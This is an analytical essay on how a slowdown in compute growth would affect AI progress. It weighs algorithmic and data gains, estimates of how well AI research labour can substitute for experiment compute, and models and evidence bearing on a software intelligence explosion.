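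But the 88% is larger than the share of progress that would have been lost without further scaling. Even at 2017 compute levels, a modern transformer would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77, which is more than half of the total gain up to 2023 when measured in orders of magnitude. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, labs would have kept this gain and lost only its later growth.

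The estimates for 2023 also extend the measured trends by four or five orders of magnitude, since the largest experiments used only about 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would greatly change the total, and researchers have spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. The study stops at 2023, before developers began using reinforcement learning heavily, and the newer methods could depend even more on scale, or less.

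### How much of the progress is better data

Better training data may explain much of the progress that more compute does not. Ho's review points out that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they select and rewrite text to teach the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars a year on data.

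Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by pairing old and new training methods with old and new datasets. The methods ranged from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model, and the datasets ranged from OpenWebText (2019) to UltraFineWeb (2025). They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newest data and methods together were about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, a gain of 1.57 times a year.

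This is a useful measure of how much progress remains when training runs do not get bigger. At 1.57-fold a year, algorithms would contribute 0.20 OOM annually, compared with 0.48 at the usual threefold rate. The measure could understate progress at the frontier, because the experiments could not capture innovations that only matter in large runs, and they left out model-generated data and post-training. It could also overstate progress, because careful selection of text may help small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the datasets were also drawn from the same archive of web pages, and developers cannot keep improving their selection from a fixed archive indefinitely.

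Better data can partly offset a compute slowdown, because labs can buy expert-written problems or training tasks without buying more chips. But they still need chips to test which data work, and if budgets are flat, spending on data might be flat too. According to Ho's review, frontier models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than gains that depend on scale.

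### Strong models on small budgets

Several developers have reached high performance with far less compute than the leaders used. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In a review, Ho calculates 2-fold to 5-fold progress a year from such comparisons. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent less than 5% of what OpenAI had spent on research compute.

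In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt attributed most of the previous two years' progress to algorithms, and estimated that they improved about 4.5-fold a year. Greenblatt thought a developer could use GPT-4's compute and the newest methods to train a model not much worse than o3, then OpenAI's best. If so, recent gains did not require training runs with much more total compute, although o3 used far more reinforcement learning than its predecessor.

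Followers have an advantage, however, because they can read about successful ideas, or simply learn that something is possible, without running the experiments that failed. They can also train a model on the output of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Estimates of a small model's compute usually leave out the compute used for the stronger model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

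If discovering methods took much more compute than imitating them, followers should be able to devote a larger share of their research compute to final training runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. Models trained with little compute show that established methods work at that scale. They are much weaker evidence that a leading lab could discover the next method with so little compute, particularly if all the leaders that followers learn from were short of compute at the same time.

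### The delay before algorithms slow down

Greenblatt's lag of two or three years between slower growth in compute and slower progress in AI is plausible because labs would keep the chips they already had, and researchers would still have undeveloped ideas from earlier experiments.

The equation for algorithmic progress from earlier sections gives a rough idea of how long the effect takes. Suppose progress has been steady because research effort (here, experiment compute and staff combined) grew just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and then compute and hiring both freeze. In that case:

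years until algorithmic progress halves = 1 ÷ ln(yearly growth of research effort before the freeze)

By the AI Futures Project's estimates, research effort now grows about 1.8-fold a year, and the pace of algorithmic progress would halve 1.7 years after a freeze. If research effort were growing about 1.45-fold a year, as the group projects for 2030, the halving would take 2.7 years. Greenblatt's figure is close to these, though it covers AI progress as a whole.

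The decline also slows over time. If the rate of progress halves in two years, it takes another four to halve again, because researchers make discoveries less often and so use up the easy ideas more slowly.

A long lag implies that research depends only moderately on compute. If research effort rose in proportion to experiment compute, and compute had been growing fourfold a year, a freeze would halve algorithmic progress in under nine months.

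### How much algorithms would offset

Better algorithms appear to depend partly on more compute. Researchers have made many important discoveries with little compute, and better data helps even in small runs. But leading labs use most of their research compute to find and test improvements, and some of the gains that earlier studies credited to new algorithms came from larger runs.

In an intermediate case, algorithmic progress eventually halves, from threefold to 1.7-fold a year. The AI Futures Project's estimates imply roughly this slowdown if growth in experiment compute falls from threefold to 1.4-fold a year and labs keep hiring at the current rate. The new rate is also close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured in small runs of fixed size.

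Under proportional slowing, total progress slows by 76%, the same as compute growth, so algorithms offset none of the slowdown. They offset more of it when total progress slows less. The table leaves out the lag and any extra help from AI researchers. Its last column gives the date for reaching a milestone that is 6 OOMs away as of December 2026, if budgets level off at the end of 2028.

| Dependence on compute | Algorithmic progress per year after the slowdown | Fall in total progress | Share of the slowdown offset | Milestone reached |
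|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 42% | 44% | early 2035 |
| Partial | 1.7-fold | 64% | 15% | late 2038 |
| Full | 1.3-fold | 76% | 0% | 2043 |

If algorithms had been improving faster before the slowdown, they would offset more of it, unless their progress depended fully on compute, in which case they would still offset nothing. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, they would offset 62% of the slowdown if their progress did not depend on compute, and 21% if the slowdown halved their progress.

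## Whether AI researchers can replace missing compute

The estimates of how far better algorithms would offset a slowdown left out extra help from AI. But a lab that can't afford many more chips could still gain a lot of research labour if its models get better at research. How much this would help depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. A careful researcher can learn more from each run or work out in advance that an idea will fail, but some questions can only be answered by training a model.

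Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and the scarce input eventually limits output. At 0, firms need them in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes.

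### A lab with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a lab starts with one unit of experiment compute, K, and one unit of research labour, L, and that both matter equally. A standard formula for the speed of its research is:

speed = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. When K and L are both 1, the speed is 1 for any σ. The table shows the speed when the lab has only a tenth of the compute.

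| σ | Speed with the same labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.46 | 32 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 0.28 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If σ is 0.83, a hundredfold increase in labour almost exactly makes up for the missing chips, but if it is 0.71, no amount of labour restores even 60% of the lab's old speed. Whether AI researchers can replace the missing compute therefore depends on a fairly small difference in σ, and nobody has measured σ anywhere near that precisely.

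### What four labs' choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure it, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on labs trying to keep costs down. When chips get cheaper relative to salaries, a lab that can use compute in place of people will buy much more compute per employee. This gives an equation they could fit to 27 observations, one per lab and year:

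ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(average pay ÷ price of compute) + constant

The result was a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

A second version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It uses the number of such experiments a lab can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute, in place of raw compute. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and frontier experiments look like near-perfect complements.

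The two versions give different results because one uses the price of computing and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Computing became far cheaper relative to pay, and labs used far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and researchers can substitute for each other. But training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Labs kept paying for these experiments when they could have hired more people instead, which suggests that they need both.

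Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Denain and Wu's later accounts instead put final training runs at only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year, although the categories may not match. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Assuming a constant ratio is especially problematic for the frontier-experiments version, because it fixes the number of experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain a suspiciously high R-squared of 0.98.

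The substitutes result is fragile too. When the two economists calculated the price of compute differently, σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. They also point out that adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

For a lab on a flat budget, the disagreement matters less than it seems to. If σ is about 2.6, slower compute growth holds research back, but AI researchers can make up for it. If σ is near zero and progress depends on frontier experiments, AI researchers add little, but the slowdown itself also does fairly little harm. On a flat budget, research compute and the compute used in the largest training runs both grow at the hardware rate, so the lab can run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

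Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, a software intelligence explosion is possible only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers would eventually have set off an explosion without any AI, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that research labour improves algorithms fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

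### Davidson's case that compute is a weak limit

People who argue that compute would stop an intelligence explosion usually take their value of σ from other industries. Epoch AI, for example, cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculated that with such an estimate, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers using today's chips could improve algorithms only about six times as fast as now. Across the range of estimates from the wider economy, the maximum is between 2 and about 100 times today's speed.

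Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. With abundant labour, AI developers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, optimise every part of the software and come up with better ideas. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

He also objects that the economic estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Most cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms adapt their way of working to whatever they have plenty of, and estimates of σ tend to be closer to 1. Fast AI researchers might adapt in days or weeks.

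Davidson also argues that experiments will need less compute as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. This doesn't help if only experiments near the frontier count, because better algorithms also make frontier models more capable, and experiments have to match them. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If those experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

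Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. In that range, fixed compute limits research weakly at first and strongly as labour grows. With the same chips, 100 times the labour speeds up research 10-fold if σ is 1 and 6-fold if σ is 0.83. With 100,000 times the labour, the speedups are 316-fold and 20-fold. Davidson's estimate, which he calls very tentative, is a 10–40% chance that labs could gain at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute within a year without more hardware.

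One reply to the essay strengthened the case. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight OOMs and the number of researchers by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would have become a hard limit long ago, and labs would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on ever cheaper chips. Their compute bills grew instead. Davidson accepted this as an argument against a low σ for raw compute, but thought it was weaker for near-frontier experiments. Their number has changed much less, and a lab has to spend more and more to keep it constant.

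Research speed is also limited, regardless of the number of chips, because many experiments build on the results of earlier ones and adding researchers doesn't shorten a training run. Davidson doubts that this limit would prevent a tenfold speed-up, but he thinks it applies to some extent.

### Why the loop may be too weak

AI researchers could fail to replace compute even if σ were 1, because ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on how much further progress each improvement in AI leads to. If a 10% improvement leads to another 10%, the loop sustains itself, but if it leads to about 2%, the gains soon become negligible.

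*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts compute's share of research input at about two thirds, with σ equal to 1. When only labour can grow, these values cut the returns to research by a factor of about three, to below the level at which the loop would sustain itself. The paper proposes testing these assumptions directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. No lab is known to have published such a test. Much of the theory also avoids the problem. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human research labour, but explicitly leaves out the possibility that experiments become the bottleneck.

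The technologist Naam (2026) is more pessimistic in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, arguing from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even with research fully automated. He still expects very rapid progress, but thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that labs may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

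A loop that can't sustain itself can still offset part of a slowdown. If it has a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, each gain from other sources leads to further gains of 20% of its size, then 4%, and so on, which add up to 25%. At a tenth of the strength, the total is 11%. In the intermediate case from the previous section, flat budgets cut progress from 1.08 OOMs a year to about 0.38, and these boosts would raise it only to between 0.42 and 0.48. Naam published this in September 2026, before METR estimated how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic. If METR is right, the loop is probably stronger than he thought. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

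### A tenfold cut in compute

A 2026 analysis, built on a modified version of the AI Futures Model, tests more directly how well labour replaces compute. It compares two labs at the same level of capability. One holds its compute and staff constant, while the other loses 90% of its research compute and then holds its staff and remaining compute constant. In the median simulation, the second lab takes about 6 times as long as the first to reach any later milestone, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

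The modification concerns how effective compute builds up. Most models, like the arithmetic in earlier sections, multiply all the training compute so far by the current quality of algorithms. For a sudden cut, that gives odd results. Cutting the total tenfold would make the lab's best model instantly worse, although the lab still has it. Leaving the total alone would let each new algorithm improve training that finished years ago, at no cost. The modified version adds up effective compute year by year, so that a better algorithm helps only the training that comes after it:

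effective compute gained per year = T × A

T is the training compute used per year and A is the accumulated gain from algorithms. Algorithms improve as before:

growth rate of A ∝ research effort ÷ A^p

Here p says how quickly ideas get harder to find, and does the same job as β in earlier equations.

Let k be the cut in compute, r the resulting fall in research effort and N the slowdown. The formula for N takes three steps:

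1. At a given level of capability, the smaller lab gains effective compute N times more slowly, but has k times less compute to train with. Its algorithms must therefore be better than the other lab's by a factor of k ÷ N.
2. Better algorithms mean that it has already used up more of the easy ideas. Its algorithms therefore improve more slowly by a factor of r × (k ÷ N)^p.
3. Once things have settled, each lab's effective compute grows at the same rate as its algorithms, so this factor has to equal N.

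Solving N = r × (k ÷ N)^p gives:

N = (r × k^p)^(1/(1+p))

The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in experiment compute reduces research effort by a factor of 2.5. With k = 10, r = 2.5 and p = 1, N is the square root of 25, or 5. The smaller lab needs algorithms twice as good to reach the same capability, and must find them with less than half the research effort.

If ideas never got harder to find, p would be 0 and the slowdown would be only 2.5-fold, matching the fall in research effort. If they got harder to find extremely fast, the lab could never make up for its missing chips with better algorithms, and N would approach the full factor of ten.

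Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from not knowing how fast algorithms improve today. For a given growth in research effort, faster progress means that ideas are getting harder to find more slowly. If research effort grows 1.8-fold a year, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and progress has been steady:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Implied p | Slowdown from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
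| 10-fold | 0.26 | 3.3 |
| 3-fold | 0.54 | 4 |
| 1.8-fold | 1 | 5 |

These figures are lower than the simulated median of 6, probably because the simulations cover a period when AI does much of the research and experiments limit progress more than they do now. With p at 1, a slowdown of 6 requires research effort to fall 3.6-fold instead of 2.5-fold. When the cut comes two years before an Automated Coder, the simulated median drops to about 5. However, the model may understate the slowdown because it treats training as one continuous run. Real labs sometimes start again from scratch, which would take a lab with few chips much longer.

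If a lab's budget is flat and its compute grows 1.4-fold a year instead of fourfold, the gap between the two growth paths widens by a factor of 2.86 each year and reaches a factor of ten after about 2.2 years. A lab whose budget levelled off at the end of 2028 would, by early 2031, have a tenth of the compute that fourfold growth would have given it.

That doesn't mean its progress would be six times slower at that point, because the lab keeps its old chips and adds to them, while both labs in the simulation have stopped growing. At the growth rates in earlier sections, flat budgets slow progress by a factor of about three to four in the long run. The sixfold figure is a better guide to how much the missing compute would slow progress during a final stretch too short for compute growth to matter much, such as the months in which AI takes over a lab's research.

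### The evidence from Anthropic

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is the best available evidence on whether AI labour speeds up research when chips are limited. METR's staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees between August 12 and October 29, 2026. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Most of the team agreed on it, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

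The public evidence for the speed-up comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main result of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

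METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is weaker still, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. According to METR, Anthropic justified its redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check whether it considered a shortage of chips. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned review of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. That review might have helped test Tadepalli's suggestion that extra research compute explains much of the acceleration.

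If the estimate is right, σ is not near zero, because at that value no amount of extra labour could speed up algorithmic progress by the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra inferred. With σ at 1 and equal weights, researchers would have to get about 6 to 9 times as much done on the same chips to produce that speedup. With σ at 0.71, they would have to get 11 to 22 times as much done. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which fits a σ of either 0.71 or 1, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

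Strong complementarity between researchers and compute is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's estimate, unless growth in research compute accounts for most of the result. But the estimate can't distinguish an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.71 from one of 1, and a lab's ability to replace lost compute changes most between those values.

One researcher reports that people at their lab used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. This suggests that AI helps by reducing the labour needed for experiments that the lab's chips could already have run. A lab can gain a lot this way, but only until its chips are fully used, after which further experiments have to wait.

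Cotra points out that AI's help also has to keep growing to hold the new rate, because ideas get harder to find. A flat budget raises the requirement further. With σ at 1 and equal weights on labour and compute, research labour would have to grow an extra 2.9-fold every year to make up for compute growing 1.4-fold instead of fourfold. That would keep algorithms improving but would not offset the smaller training runs.

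### AI researchers need chips too

Limited compute also constrains AI labour, because AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers as separate inputs to better algorithms, and a shortage of either can weaken recursive self-improvement.

This changes the example at the start of the section. Suppose AI does all the research and the lab loses nine tenths of all its chips. Labour and experiment compute then both fall tenfold, and so does research speed in the formula, whatever σ is, because the lab has no plentiful input to substitute for the scarce one.

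In practice, the lab would lose less than that, because it keeps its human staff and better algorithms let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers. The world's capacity to run AI agents has been growing faster than its raw computing power. If this continued, AI labour would keep growing faster than experiment compute on a flat budget.

Each extra worker also adds less than the last. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hundred times as many coders would only double research effort, or perhaps triple it if the lab had more researchers as well. On those figures, replacing a tenfold loss of experiment compute would take roughly 50 to 400 times as many workers. A lab short of chips would do better to run fewer AI researchers and use the chips for experiments. But a model that chooses better experiments may need no more chips than a worse one, so better judgement is the most likely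 way for AI to replace missing compute.

The same overlap matters for anyone who wants to slow AI down by limiting compute. Larsen and Dean propose a cap on compute for capabilities research that covers experiments, training, producing training data, and running AI systems inside the company for that research. A company therefore couldn't get around the cap by replacing experiments with AI researchers.

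The rough estimate of a one-year delay fits the formula used for the tenfold cut if the intelligence explosion is already close. Going from 64% of the company's compute to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. If p is 1 and compute has the same effect on research effort as before, progress would be about 2.8 times slower. That would add a year to progress that would otherwise have taken about seven months. If the remaining progress would have taken three years, the same cut would add more than five years.
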